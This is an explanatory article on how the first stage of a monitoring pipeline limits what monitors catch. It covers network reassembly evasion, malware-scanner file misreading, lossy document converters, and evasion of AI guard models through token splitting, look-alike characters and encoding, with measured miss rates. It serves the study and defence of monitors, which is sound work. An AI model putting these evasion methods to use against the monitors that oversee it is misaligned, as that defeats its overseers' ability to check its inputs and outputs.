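# Weak first stages in AI monitoring pipelines

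## What a monitoring pipeline is and what its first stage does

A monitoring pipeline is a chain of steps for deciding whether to allow an input, output or action, block it, or send it for review. Social networks run these pipelines on users' posts, and AI companies run them on users' requests and on their models' answers and actions. Many of these pipelines start with a cheaper or simpler step, and whatever makes the decision doesn't receive the original item.

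To catch abusive captions, a photo-sharing service might use a text-recognition program to extract the words from each uploaded picture and a language model to decide, from those words alone, whether the picture may be posted. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar child-safety filter, whose language model receives the extracted text and a list of detected objects but no pixels.

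The text-recognition program in this example is the *first stage*, or front end, which determines what the rest of the pipeline receives. The language model is the *judge*, the later stage that makes the decision from the first stage's output. In other pipelines the judge is a fixed rule or a person. The *recipient* is whoever finally looks at the picture. A recipient can also be a program that opens a file or a model that reads a web page.

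The recipient sees a picture, while the judge receives the text that a text-recognition program extracts from it. This usually makes no difference, but the program may misread or miss a handwritten word that any person can read. An *interpretation mismatch* occurs when the monitor and the recipient read the same content differently in this way.

### Selecting and converting

A *selecting* first stage passes some items on for closer checking and lets the others through unchecked. A *converting* first stage replaces the original with a parsed, extracted, transcribed or summarised version. Some first stages do both.

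Pipelines use selection mostly to cut costs. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes TikTok's moderation system, which faces hundreds of millions of new videos a day, far too many for a large model that can interpret video. A light program, the router, compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk ones and passes on only those that resemble them. The router removes 97.5% of the traffic, and the whole system costs 1.5% as much as running the large model on everything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that chatbots have the same problem, since checking every exchange with a second model about as capable as the first could double the cost.

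A *cascade* is a series of classifiers in which one that uses little compute screens everything and one that uses more compute checks only what the first flags. The design is much older than language models, and its best-known early use was finding faces in photographs.

The reasons for conversion are more varied. One is speed. Panchal and colleagues' pipeline takes about 120 milliseconds per image, while the two models they tested that process the image directly take 1,136 to 4,138. Another is length, since the record of a long agent session may exceed what a language model can read at once, or may cost too much to read in full. And some judges can't process the original, such as a text-only model, which needs a transcript of a recording, or a rule engine, which needs numbers.

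### Three ways to miss something

A pipeline can miss a harmful item because the first stage never passes it to the judge, because the first stage alters it, or because the judge receives it intact and gets it wrong. A better judge can't catch an item it never receives. It also can't do much about altered items, because no judge can tell a harmful item from a harmless one if the first stage converts both to the same output.

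Facebook (2019) drew part of this distinction when it listed four reasons why people see harmful content on its site. Two concern delay. The other two are that nobody detected or reported the content, and that someone flagged it but the company wrongly left it alone. The list has no separate entry for content that arrived altered.

The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels as an open stream, which gives a rare chance to see where real misses happen. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random posts from 2025 and judged 27 of them harmful. Bluesky had labelled 6 of them. Seventeen of the 27 needed a label that human moderators mostly apply by hand, such as "rude" or "threat", and Bluesky had caught none of those 17. Moderators usually see only posts that users report or that surface in some other way, so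 most likely no moderator ever looked at them.

Bluesky handles images differently. A commercial classifier scores each image on about a hundred visual categories, and a rule engine applies a label when certain scores cross fixed thresholds. To find out why this system misses harmful posts, Singh and colleagues found the most similar unlabelled post for each of 336 labelled image posts and ran these matches through the public version of the rules. The rules flagged 47, and two annotators found 36 harmful posts among the remaining 289. In 22 of those 36, a score that the rules use was near but below its threshold. In the other 14, the high scores were all in categories that no rule uses.

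Both groups look like failures of the judge, because the evidence was in the numbers and the rule engine didn't act on it. The 14 are debatable, though. Choosing which scores to read could count as part of the front end, in which case the evidence was lost before it reached the judge. The boundary between stages is partly a convention, and any claim about which stage failed depends on it. The public rules may also differ from the ones Bluesky now runs, although they reproduced 311 of its 336 original labels.

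### The recall rule

*Recall* is the share of harmful items that a stage or a pipeline catches, and the false-negative rate is one minus recall. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that a stage or pipeline flags. For a cascade of two stages,

$$R = r_1 \times r_2$$

where $R$ is the recall of the whole, $r_1$ is the recall of the first stage and $r_2$ is the recall of the judge on the items it receives. Since $r_2$ can't exceed 1, $R$ can't exceed $r_1$.

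The general form, for any number of stages, comes from the face detector in *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2001). The cascade's detection rate is the product of its stages' detection rates, and its false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates. Ten stages that each keep 99% of the faces keep about 90% between them. If each also lets through 30% of the non-faces, only about 6 non-faces in a million survive all ten. Because misses add up across stages while later stages remove most false alarms, an early stage should miss almost nothing, even if it flags far too much. Viola and Jones tuned their early stages this way. Their simplest filter kept every face in the validation data and passed 40% of the non-faces. In a companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, they call such a filter a "classification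 pre-filter".

Suppose a platform handles a million items, of which 100 are harmful. The first stage has a recall of 90%, so 90 harmful items reach the judge. The judge catches 95% of those, or 85.5 on average. Of the 14.5 harmful items the pipeline misses, the first stage misses 10 and the judge misses 4.5.

| First-stage recall | Judge's recall on what it receives | Caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
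| 90% | 95% | 85.5 |
| 90% | 100% | 90 |
| 98% | 95% | 93.1 |
| 98% | 70% | 68.6 |

A perfect judge would raise the total only to 90, while keeping the old judge and raising the first stage's recall to 98% would raise it to 93.1. The last row shows the opposite case, a first stage with high recall and a mediocre judge. A perfect first stage would add only 1.4 items in that case, while a perfect judge would add 29.4. The formula is symmetrical, so the stage with the lower recall limits the total more.

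The formula uses the judge's recall on what it receives, so a recall figure from a separate benchmark, where the judge was tested by itself, can't simply be put into it. Suppose a judge catches 95 of 100 harmful items when it sees them all, and is then placed behind a first stage that loses 10 of them. If all five of the judge's misses are among those 10, it still catches 90. If none are, it catches 85. If only some are, the total falls in between.

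Suppose also that the first stage escalates 10% of all traffic. The judge then reads 100,000 items instead of a million, and 90 of them are harmful. That is about one in 1,100, compared with one in 10,000 before screening. Harmless items still far outnumber harmful ones, so the judge needs a very low false-positive rate. Even at 1%, it would flag roughly 1,000 harmless items along with the 85 or so harmful ones it catches.

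Ten per cent is a realistic escalation rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports about that rate for one of the cascades that Anthropic built to catch dangerous requests to its Claude models. The first classifier can flag this many exchanges because a flag sends the exchange to the second classifier instead of refusing the user. It costs about a third as much per exchange as the second classifier, but it runs on every exchange while the second runs on only a tenth of them, so it accounts for about 77% of the total cost. Escalating 20% instead would raise the total cost by about 23%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many more harmful exchanges would reach the second classifier.

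Kramár and colleagues use a variant in which the first stage can also flag prompts on its own. Their probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors, clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to a language model. Total recall is then the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, plus the share it sends on multiplied by the language model's recall on those. The probe still limits total recall, because harmful prompts that it clears never reach the language model.

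When the first stage converts items, every item reaches the judge, so $r_1$ instead means the share of harmful items whose evidence survives the conversion. In this case $r_1$ is not a strict ceiling, because the judge may still flag a garbled item if it looks odd or if another part of it reveals the harm.

### Why a first-stage miss leaves no alert

When a selecting first stage flags something harmless, the judge reviews it and usually clears it, which leaves a record that engineers can count. A harmful item that the stage misses gets no further check, so there is no disagreement between stages to reveal the mistake. In the worked example, the ten missed items are among 900,000 unchecked ones, or one in 90,000, so a reviewer who sampled a thousand at random would almost certainly find none of them. Conversion errors are hard to spot for a different reason. The judge reads innocuous text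 and approves it, so the log entry looks like a correct decision.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that a platform can't measure recall without finding violations among the items it left up. User reports can only put an upper limit on recall. If $T$ is the number of correct removals and $C$ is the number of items the platform took down only after a confirmed report, then recall is at most $T/(T+C)$. In the paper's invented example, a million removals and 140,000 such reports limit recall to at most 87.7%, even if every removal was correct. Fewer reports raise this limit, but no number of reports, including zero, can show that recall is high.

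Tests that start from flagged items also can't show what the first stage missed. Wang and colleagues evaluated TikTok's large model on 50,000 videos sampled from the router's output. This is a sensible way to compare judges, since it is the material the judge will face, but the sample can't include any video that the router discarded. They acknowledge that the router leaves "a risk of missed detection". In live trials the system took action on 41% more content, which is good evidence that it caught more than before but doesn't show how much it still missed.

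The two kinds of test gave very different results on Bluesky. When Singh and colleagues checked posts that Bluesky had flagged, they agreed with 83.7% of the labels, which on its own would suggest that the system worked well. In the random sample, its recall was 22%. That estimate is based on only 27 harmful posts, and its 95% interval runs from about 11% to 41%, but even 41% would be poor recall.

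By 2021, Facebook's systems were finding over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. But Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and preferred to estimate how much violating content people actually see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a current system for making such estimates. The system draws a random sample of views every day, weighted towards widely seen and risky content so that looking for rare misses is practical. It corrects for the weighting and uses a language model that can also process images to label the sample.

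Such an audit works only if the auditor examines the original. An auditor that reads the same extracted text as the judge will also miss whatever the extraction left out, and will report no problem. Agarwal and colleagues raise a related worry that if the classifier, the second reviewer and the audit all misinterpret a policy rule in the same way, the error will go undetected.

This gives us reason to suspect that the first stage is the weak point of a monitoring pipeline. Operators can improve a judge from its own logs, while errors in the stage before it can accumulate for a long time before anyone notices. But designers have known since at least 2001 that an early filter must miss almost nothing, and many set its threshold accordingly, which leaves the hard borderline cases to the judge. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the first stage is usually the weak point or only sometimes,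 because the arithmetic treats the stages alike. To find out, we need to look at systems in which someone measured the stages separately, or in which something went wrong badly enough to show which stage had failed.

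## Parsers that read traffic and files differently from their recipients

Network engineers measured failures of this kind long before anyone monitored language models. A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when it recognises an attack. Most commercial systems of the 1990s were passive, meaning they read a copy of the traffic and couldn't delay or change it. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that this design has a basic flaw, because the copied traffic doesn't contain enough information to work out what the receiving computer will do with it. Vern Paxson described several of the same problems at about the same time, while building his own intrusion detection system.

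### How a monitor comes to inspect a different message

Computers send a message over the internet as a series of packets, small blocks of data that may arrive out of order, more than once or not at all. Each packet carries a number that shows where its contents belong, and routers may split it into smaller fragments. In a process called *reassembly*, the receiving computer discards packets that break its rules, joins the fragments and puts everything in order.

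The monitor also has to reassemble packets into a message, because the text that reveals an attack may span several packets. Its reassembly code is a converting first stage. Its judge is usually a pattern matcher, which searches the message for text found in known attacks.

The pattern matcher searches the right message only if the monitor accepts exactly the packets that the recipient accepts and reassembles them the same way. Ptacek and Newsham named two ways this can fail. In *insertion*, the monitor accepts a packet that the recipient rejects, so the monitor's version of the message contains extra data. In *evasion*, the monitor rejects a packet that the recipient accepts, so its version has a gap.

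Making a monitor stricter makes it less prone to insertion but more prone to evasion. The only safe setting is the one the recipient uses, and recipients differ. For example, when two packets are marked for the same place in a message but carry different data, some operating systems keep the earlier packet and others keep the later one. Ptacek and Newsham called a case ambiguous if the monitor can't settle it without a second source of information, and they listed nine such cases. Six depend on the recipient's operating system, two on the layout of the network between monitor and recipient, and one on the recipient's configuration.

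### Four products and one known attack

Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular intrusion detection products of the time: RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and Network Flight Recorder (NFR). They used one well-known attack on web servers, which all four products detected when it was sent normally. They then ran up to 25 more tests that changed only how the packets carried the attack. A real computer on the network received the packets, which showed what got through. Since each product's judge could already recognise the attack, a miss in these tests suggested that the first stage had failed.

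Ptacek and Newsham tested four network intrusion detection systems, and none detected the attack when it arrived in fragments, even when the fragments were complete and in order. They concluded that a skilled attacker could completely evade all four.

NFR's pattern matcher didn't work on messages that had arrived in fragments, even though a separate test showed that NFR could join fragments correctly. A product can therefore contain the right parser and still fail because its components don't work together properly.

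SessionWall-3 was the strictest of the four monitors. It passed all three tests of whether a monitor ignores packets the recipient would discard, while RealSecure and NFR failed all three. But when the data came earlier in the connection than usual, SessionWall-3 missed the attack, and RealSecure and NFR caught it.

RealSecure also had a replay screen that let an administrator watch a connection. The screen reassembled packets less carefully than the pattern matcher did, and it showed them in order of arrival even when that order was wrong. An administrator who used it to check the pattern matcher could have seen a version of the message that differed from both the matcher's and the recipient's.

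The test is a limited comparison of the products. Ptacek and Newsham had access to NetRanger only through a customer's installation, so they had to skip several tests. NFR was a toolkit for building monitors, not a finished detector. Ptacek and Newsham also warned against ranking the products by how many tests each failed, because a single bug could cause many failures.

These results also affect how to use the recall rule, because $r_1$ can be much lower against an attacker than on ordinary traffic. Suppose that one harmful message in a thousand happens to arrive in a form that the monitor reassembles wrongly. Then $r_1$, here the share of harmful messages that survive reassembly, is 0.999 on ordinary traffic. An attacker who knows about the mismatch can send every message in that form, which reduces $r_1$ to zero. Attackers can also look for gaps in the judge, but a gap in the pattern matcher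 usually hides one attack or one family of attacks, while a reassembly error can hide any attack.

### Making both sides read the same thing

Some of the errors were bugs that could be fixed in the monitor's code, such as failing to verify a checksum. Even a carefully written monitor can't resolve the ambiguous cases on its own. For these, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a *traffic normaliser*, a device that rewrites traffic before it reaches either the monitor or the recipient. If two packets carry different data for the same position, the normaliser can overwrite the later data with the earlier. The monitor then doesn't need to know which version the recipient would have used, because both packets now carry the same data.

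The normaliser works because it changes what the recipient reads as well as what the monitor reads. Handley and colleagues went through the packet format field by field and found more than 70 changes for the normaliser to make.

Handley and colleagues built a version called norm and ran it on a PC that would have cost under $1,000. On 100,000 packets of recorded traffic from a research laboratory, norm processed about 101,000 packets a second, compared with 727,000 when the PC only copied them. They judged this fast enough for a busy 100-megabit connection. The recording contained nothing unusual, yet norm made 112,308 changes to it, more than one per packet on average. Most were routine, such as resetting a counter. Tiny fragments in scrambled order were much harder to process, and throughput fell from 86 to 41 megabits a second as the scrambling got worse.

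To check that norm made the right changes, its developers edited recorded traffic to contain a given anomaly, ran it through the program and inspected the result. They then ran the result through again to confirm that norm left it unchanged. These tests support the claim that norm works as intended at a usable speed, but they don't measure how many more attacks a detector catches with a normaliser in front of it, which is the figure an operator would most want.

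Normalising can also interfere with legitimate traffic. Every packet carries a counter that limits how many routers it may pass through, and a monitor can't reliably tell whether a packet with a low count will reach its destination. The normaliser can remove the doubt by raising the count, but this breaks traceroute, a common diagnostic tool that relies on the count running out. Restarting the normaliser causes a more serious problem, because it loses its record of the settings two computers negotiated at the start of their connection. One of these settings lets fast long-distance connections run at full speed. Handley and colleagues knew of no fully reliable way to recover it from later traffic, so a cautious site has to give the feature up or store the details somewhere that survives a restart.

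The normaliser needs memory to compare packets, and an attacker can try to fill it. When a passive monitor runs out of memory, it *fails open*, so traffic continues without inspection. A normaliser can *fail closed* and stop traffic it can't process, but Handley and colleagues point out that this gives an attacker a way to cut off legitimate users.

Some ambiguities remain even then. The internet's main transport protocol lets a sender mark one character as urgent, and a setting in the receiving program determines whether that character stays in the text. The same packet can therefore deliver "robot" or "root". Both readings are correct, and the normaliser can't determine from the packet which one applies.

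In a case like this, the monitor can follow both readings in parallel. This works if the same reading applies throughout the connection, as it does for the urgent marker in every protocol that Handley and colleagues knew. But if each ambiguous packet can be read either way independently of the others, $n$ such packets produce up to $2^n$ readings, which is more than a million for twenty packets.

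Another approach avoids the side effects of rewriting traffic by giving the monitor each recipient's reassembly rules instead. Handley and colleagues doubted that a large site could keep a complete record of its computers and network layout. Even with such a record, the monitor would need a working model of every version of every operating system and application in use. Later researchers automated part of this work with tools that probe the computers on a network and build a profile of each, which the monitor uses to choose its rules. But a profile depends on the accuracy of the last probe, and it goes out of date when someone updates or replaces a machine.

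The most complete remedy is to put the monitor on the recipient, where it can read the message after the operating system has reassembled it. Handley and colleagues set this option aside because it means installing and maintaining software on every machine, while a few network monitors can cover a whole site cheaply.

### Scanners that misread files

Malware scanners have the same problem with files. A scanner typically identifies a file's type, unpacks the file by the rules for that type, and searches the contents for signatures of known malware. To keep up with large volumes of files, many scanners search only for signatures for the type they identified. The application that later opens the file uses its own rules to identify and unpack it.

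Jana and Shmatikov (2012), in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, described two ways a scanner can misread a file. In a chameleon attack, the scanner gets the file's type wrong. In a werewolf attack, it gets the type right but reads the file's internal structure differently from the operating system or application. Neither attack requires changing the malicious code, so even simple viruses that scanners otherwise detect easily can get through. Jana and Shmatikov conclude that file processing "has become the weakest link of malware defense".

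The argument is persuasive for the files described. The malicious code stays the same and the scanner already has a signature for it, so a better signature wouldn't help. Calling file processing the weakest link is a broader claim, because it means that file processing is a bigger problem than any other reason scanners miss malware, including the lack of signatures for new malware. To support it fully, someone would have to collect malware that got past scanners in real use and count how much got through because of a parsing error.

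A scanner that misreads a file's structure searches altered contents. If it misidentifies the file's type, it may never run the right check, much as a first stage that selects items can drop one before the judge receives it. Some newer systems use a machine-learning classifier to choose the detector for each file, and that classifier can also choose the wrong one.

Antivirus products still had this weakness in March 2026. *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (Malwarebytes, 2026) reports that about 60 of 63 common products missed malware in a malformed archive because many relied on the archive's own description of its contents. However, only a custom program could open the archive correctly.

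In principle, the network remedies also work for files. A mail server could rebuild each attachment in a standard form and deliver the rebuilt copy, but this could break features people use. Copying the recipient's rules looks harder than for network traffic, because the server may not know which program will open the attachment, or on which computer. A scanner inside the application could inspect what the application has unpacked, but every application would need one.

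### Ordinary documents that lose part of their meaning

All the mismatches so far need someone to exploit them. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, studied a loss of information that happens without an attacker. The three Amazon researchers looked at AI agents that follow company policies. Before an agent can use a policy, a converter has to turn the Word or PDF file into text. A tokenizer, which is also a kind of parser, then splits the text into the units that a language model processes. The experiments include no monitor. They test whether the agent, which is the recipient here, learns what a person would learn from looking at the page.

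Policy writers often colour or highlight the most important requirements. Zhao and colleagues scanned about 6,460 real policy documents and found deliberate red text or highlighting in 32.8% of them. In 10.3% it marked a sentence that stated an obligation. Many converters keep the words of such a sentence but drop the colour.

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.6 received a converted document and had to list the requirements that the author had singled out. The correct answers came from the formatting data in the original file, and a program scored the lists by matching words. The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of correct items that are listed):

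$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On 76 documents, the model scored 0.690 with a parser that Zhao and colleagues wrote to preserve formatting, 0.150 with the popular converter docling, and 0.075 with plain text. The converter docx2python keeps colour and highlighting, and the model scored 0.586 with it, although the paper's introduction describes the loss of formatting as common to every mainstream converter they tested.

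Zhao and colleagues removed one kind of formatting at a time to find out which cues mattered. The score fell by 0.302 without highlighting and by 0.262 without colour. Removing bold, italics, strikethrough or typewriter-style fonts changed it by no more than 0.003. They explain that writers use bold too often for it to single anything out. That may be true, but the test would have favoured colour and highlighting anyway, because it defined a marked requirement as one in red or with a highlight. The result doesn't show whether bold carries important meaning in other documents.

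Wording alone is a poor substitute for the lost cue. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify marked requirements from their text. It ranked a marked requirement above an unmarked one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simple rule based on urgent-sounding words did no better than chance.

### The same words with a different result

Zhao and colleagues ran a further test on 68 documents to address the possible objection that the converters had simply lost more text. They varied only the converted text and kept the pipeline's instructions, model, images and output format the same. A language model extracted rules, warnings and procedures from each document, and a program arranged them into reference files for an agent. The researchers then measured how many of the marked requirements still had their text somewhere in those files.

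The share of requirements retained was 0.665 with the in-house parser, 0.634 with docx2python and 0.607 with docling. About a third of the requirements disappeared in every case because the pipeline condenses documents on purpose. The differences between converters were small, and their possible effect on F1 can be calculated. A model that listed every surviving requirement and nothing else would have a precision of 1 and a recall equal to the retained share $R$, so its F1 would be $2R/(1+R)$.

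| Converter | Share of marked requirements retained | Highest F1 this share allows | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' parser | 0.665 | 0.80 | 0.503 |
| docx2python | 0.634 | 0.78 | 0.258 |
| docling | 0.607 | 0.76 | 0.084 |

Missing text could lower the best possible score from 0.80 to 0.76. The measured score fell from 0.503 to 0.084, so most of the drop must have another cause. With docling, the files still held most of the requirements but no longer recorded which ones the author had marked.

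The result for docx2python is harder to interpret. Docx2python preserved the colours, yet the model did much worse with its files than with those from Zhao and colleagues' own parser. They had designed the extraction step around the labels their parser adds, such as "critical warning" for red text, which probably helped it. The result also suggests that a cue can survive one conversion and get lost in the next.

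A good parser wasn't always enough either. Zhao and colleagues repeated the main test with six models. With plain text, none scored above 0.075. With their own parser, scores ranged from 0.164 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 0.687 for Claude Opus 4.6, for which the converter had been the main limit. Claude Sonnet 5 made little use of the markings even when it received them. It found only 9% of the marked requirements, although it had passed a control test in which the document named the important requirements in words.

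The study shows that a converter can keep most of the words and still remove the information that determines the right answer. Its figures aren't miss rates for AI monitors, because nobody in the study was hiding anything and picking out highlighted requirements is a different task from recognising a harmful document or action. Still, a monitor that checks an agent against a company policy could lose the same kind of information if it read the policy through such a converter. If the agent used the same converter, the two would agree, and both could overlook what the policy's author had marked. Someone could also create mismatches in these files deliberately. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues, who found 21 points in the Office file format where a document can show one thing on screen and yield another on extraction.

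### Checks at the parser

None of the converters reported an error or missing content on any document. A health check confirms that the converter ran, which it did. Schema validation confirms that the output has the right form, which losing a colour doesn't change. A token count can catch suspiciously short output, but the converters had kept the words.

The model's answers didn't give a reliable warning either. With docling, it wrongly listed about 4% of the unmarked requirements, four times as many as with the parser that preserved the cues. With plain text, it wrongly listed 0.5%, fewer than with the cue-preserving parser. An operator watching for a rise in false alarms would have noticed at most one of these failures.

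Zhao and colleagues recommend putting checks in the parser itself. Their parser now raises an error if it reports a cue without having located the text the cue belongs to. This check caught a defect that had already affected one of their published tables, though the paper doesn't identify the defect or give the size of its effect on the results.

The assertion is useful for catching cues without text, but it misses the loss that the paper documents, in which the text survives without its cue. A converter that ignored colour altogether would always pass, because it would never report a coloured passage. A check can catch this loss only by using the original file, for example by counting the highlighted passages there and comparing that number with the number in the output.

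Such a check covers only the features its designer thought of. Zhao and colleagues' parser at first skipped headers, footers, footnotes, equations and document properties, and they discovered this only when they ran a benchmark with questions written by Microsoft. Adding the missing parts raised their score on it from 0.853 to 0.959. The parser still can't read scanned pages because it doesn't use optical character recognition.

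Plain-text conversion can leave out important information from tracked changes, the edits that Word records when someone revises a document. In 28 recorded revisions, it lost the value in 16. In 3 others it kept only the old value, so an agent would have read a rule that was no longer in force.

Parser designers must also decide how to handle a file that breaks the format's rules. One document in the collection gave a font size that the Word format doesn't allow, and a strict reader would have rejected the whole file. Zhao and colleagues chose to treat a malformed cue as absent and keep the text. This is sensible for an agent that needs the document, but it replaces an obvious failure with a silent one. A monitor that does the same should at least record each case, so that a reviewer knows which originals to open.

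## Text filters and the tokenizers they depend on

After a parser turns a file into text, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number in that list. Many tokenizers get their list from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair in a large sample of text, so common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

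Developers build their token lists from different text samples, so the lists differ. One tokenizer might split "notebook" into "note" and "book", and another into "not" and "ebook". The first split gives a model much better clues to the word's meaning.

A guard model often has a different tokenizer from the model it protects, so the two receive different tokens for the same string. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compared the tokenizers of DeBERTa, a language model that developers often adapt into classifiers, and Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta. A string that took 20 tokens in DeBERTa took about 35 in Llama Guard. The test used random sequences of tokens, so this ratio may not hold for natural text.

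SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* (2024) and HiddenLayer's *The TokenBreak Attack* (2025) report that changing how text is split into tokens can make guard models misclassify text that the protected model still understands. Meta's *Prompt Guard 2*, a small model that detects attempts to override another model's rules, includes a fix for this.

Sometimes two strings look the same but contain different characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate numbers for the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", which are identical in most fonts. It also includes invisible characters, some of which have ordinary uses, such as controlling how letters join in Persian and Hindi. A word containing such characters can look normal to a reader but may reach the guard model as an unfamiliar series of tokens.

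### How guard models handle altered text

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, tested 15 guard models on Russian requests, in clean form and after eight kinds of change to the lettering or style that kept the meaning. Their results for five of the models were:

| Guard model | Misses, clean | Misses, altered | False positives, clean | False positives, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
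| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| SingGuard-2B | 12% | 24% | 1% | 4% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Altering the requests raised the miss rate for 12 of the 15 models and lowered it for the three Llama Guard models. Those three also flagged more harmless requests, so they may simply be more likely to flag odd-looking text. The miss rates for clean and altered requests are comparable because all the altered harmful requests were made from the clean ones. The false-positive rates are less comparable because the altered harmless requests came from a harder group. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the team's own model, flagged about 5% of that group even before the requests were altered.

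Oblakov and colleagues trained their model on altered text, then tried six more rounds of data and a different training objective. These changes repeatedly improved either detection of altered harmful requests or the false alarm rate on altered harmless ones, while making the other worse. One example is text typed with the keyboard set to the wrong language, which people also do by accident. An early version missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this form, partly because a few letters were converted differently in the training data than in the test data. The released version misses 12.5% but flags 26.2% of harmless requests in the same form.

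The released model's highest miss rate, 30.7%, was on requests rewritten in an informal style. These requests used normal characters, so cleaning them up wouldn't have helped, and the judge seems to have failed.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, moderated Chinese posts before and after characters were replaced with look-alikes. Two people who saw the altered characters without any context identified 99% of them. After the replacements, the models' miss rate rose by 6.1 percentage points and their false-positive rate by 4.7, and they got wrong 24.3% of the decisions they had previously got right.

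Each model also had to transcribe the characters and state the writer's intended message, so the researchers could find the first error in each response. Depending on how strictly the researchers compared the texts, the models misread the characters in 17% to 34% of responses, read them correctly but didn't recover the message in 10% to 15%, and recovered the message but judged it wrongly in 27% to 39%. The look-alike characters can't explain all the wrong judgements, because the models chose the reference label for only about 65% of the unaltered posts in a balanced subset. With a warning about disguised characters, the models kept only 1 to 1.5 percentage points more of their correct decisions. The researchers advise against blocking text just because it looks unusual, since dialect spelling and creative typography can look much like disguised text.

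*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models against ten attack strategies and found that encoding the request reduced their scores most. YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 score on final answers was 86% overall but 35% when the request was encoded. F1 tends to fall when a test contains fewer harmful items, so if the models answering the requests gave fewer harmful answers to encoded ones, that could explain part of the drop.

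*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) provides some evidence from live use. It describes six threats that got past a guard model run by the security company Sangfor between April and June 2026. Three were new in form, including text obscured with mathematical symbols, and three were kinds of harmful content that the guard model hadn't covered. The researchers selected these six, so the even split doesn't show which type is more common.

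### Cleaning the text first

An operator can convert text to a standard form before the guard model reads it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, gives a typical sequence. The program uses a table to replace look-alike letters, and converts curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions to plain characters. It then separates accents from their letters, deletes the accents and any invisible formatting characters, and reduces repeated spaces to one. The table is necessary because standard Unicode normalisation merges only characters that Unicode defines as equivalent, and the Latin and Cyrillic "a" are defined as different letters.

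A text-cleaning program repairs only the alterations its designer thought of. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested this with attacks meant to sway a model's choice between options. With unusual Unicode characters, 34.9% of attacks succeeded. A cleaning program that the researchers finalized before seeing any results on the held-out attacks reduced this to 23.7%. Another, written with the list of attack types in mind, reduced it to 1.5%. The 1.5% figure is a poor guide to how a cleaning program would handle a new kind of alteration.

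Cleaning can also remove meaning. In Polish, "sąd" is a court and "sad" is an orchard, so a program that drops accents makes them the same word. The Polish safety classifier described in *Baszta* (2026) doesn't try to restore missing accents when it cleans text, because removing them loses information. Deleting punctuation is cruder. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that it turns "drawer-2" into "drawer2", which a robot may not recognise as the name of a drawer.

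Spelling correction has done no better. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a program that looked for suspicious words, partly by checking whether they split into unusually many tokens, and replaced each with a common word of similar spelling. The program didn't significantly recover the accuracy lost to typing errors in any of the eight combinations of four models and two tasks, and in one it significantly lowered accuracy.

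The timing of the cleaning matters too. DeBERTa-ConPara at first cleaned both its training data and the text it classified. Cleaning the training data removed altered examples that the detector could have learned from, so it now trains on raw text and cleans only the text it classifies.

As with the traffic normaliser, cleaning removes the mismatch completely only if the protected model also gets the cleaned text, which lacks the original accents and punctuation. If the operator cleans only the guard model's copy, the user's message stays intact, but the two models still read different strings.

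### Counting characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses the tokenizer to detect encoded text. Its filter divides the number of characters in a message by the number of tokens. Ordinary English has a high ratio because common words have their own tokens. Encoded text contains few strings that were common in the tokenizer's training sample, so the tokenizer splits it into short pieces. In the paper's example, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. When the passage is encoded with a simple cipher, its length stays the same but it takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

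To set the threshold, Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts, made five encoded versions of each, and looked for the ratio that best separated the originals from all the encoded versions. This threshold was 2.69 for Qwen 3's tokenizer, 2.71 for Llama 3.2's, 2.81 for Gemma 3's and 2.92 for GPT-4o's. The filter flags any message whose ratio falls below it. Its accuracy on the whole collection was between 99.7% and 99.9%, depending on the tokenizer.

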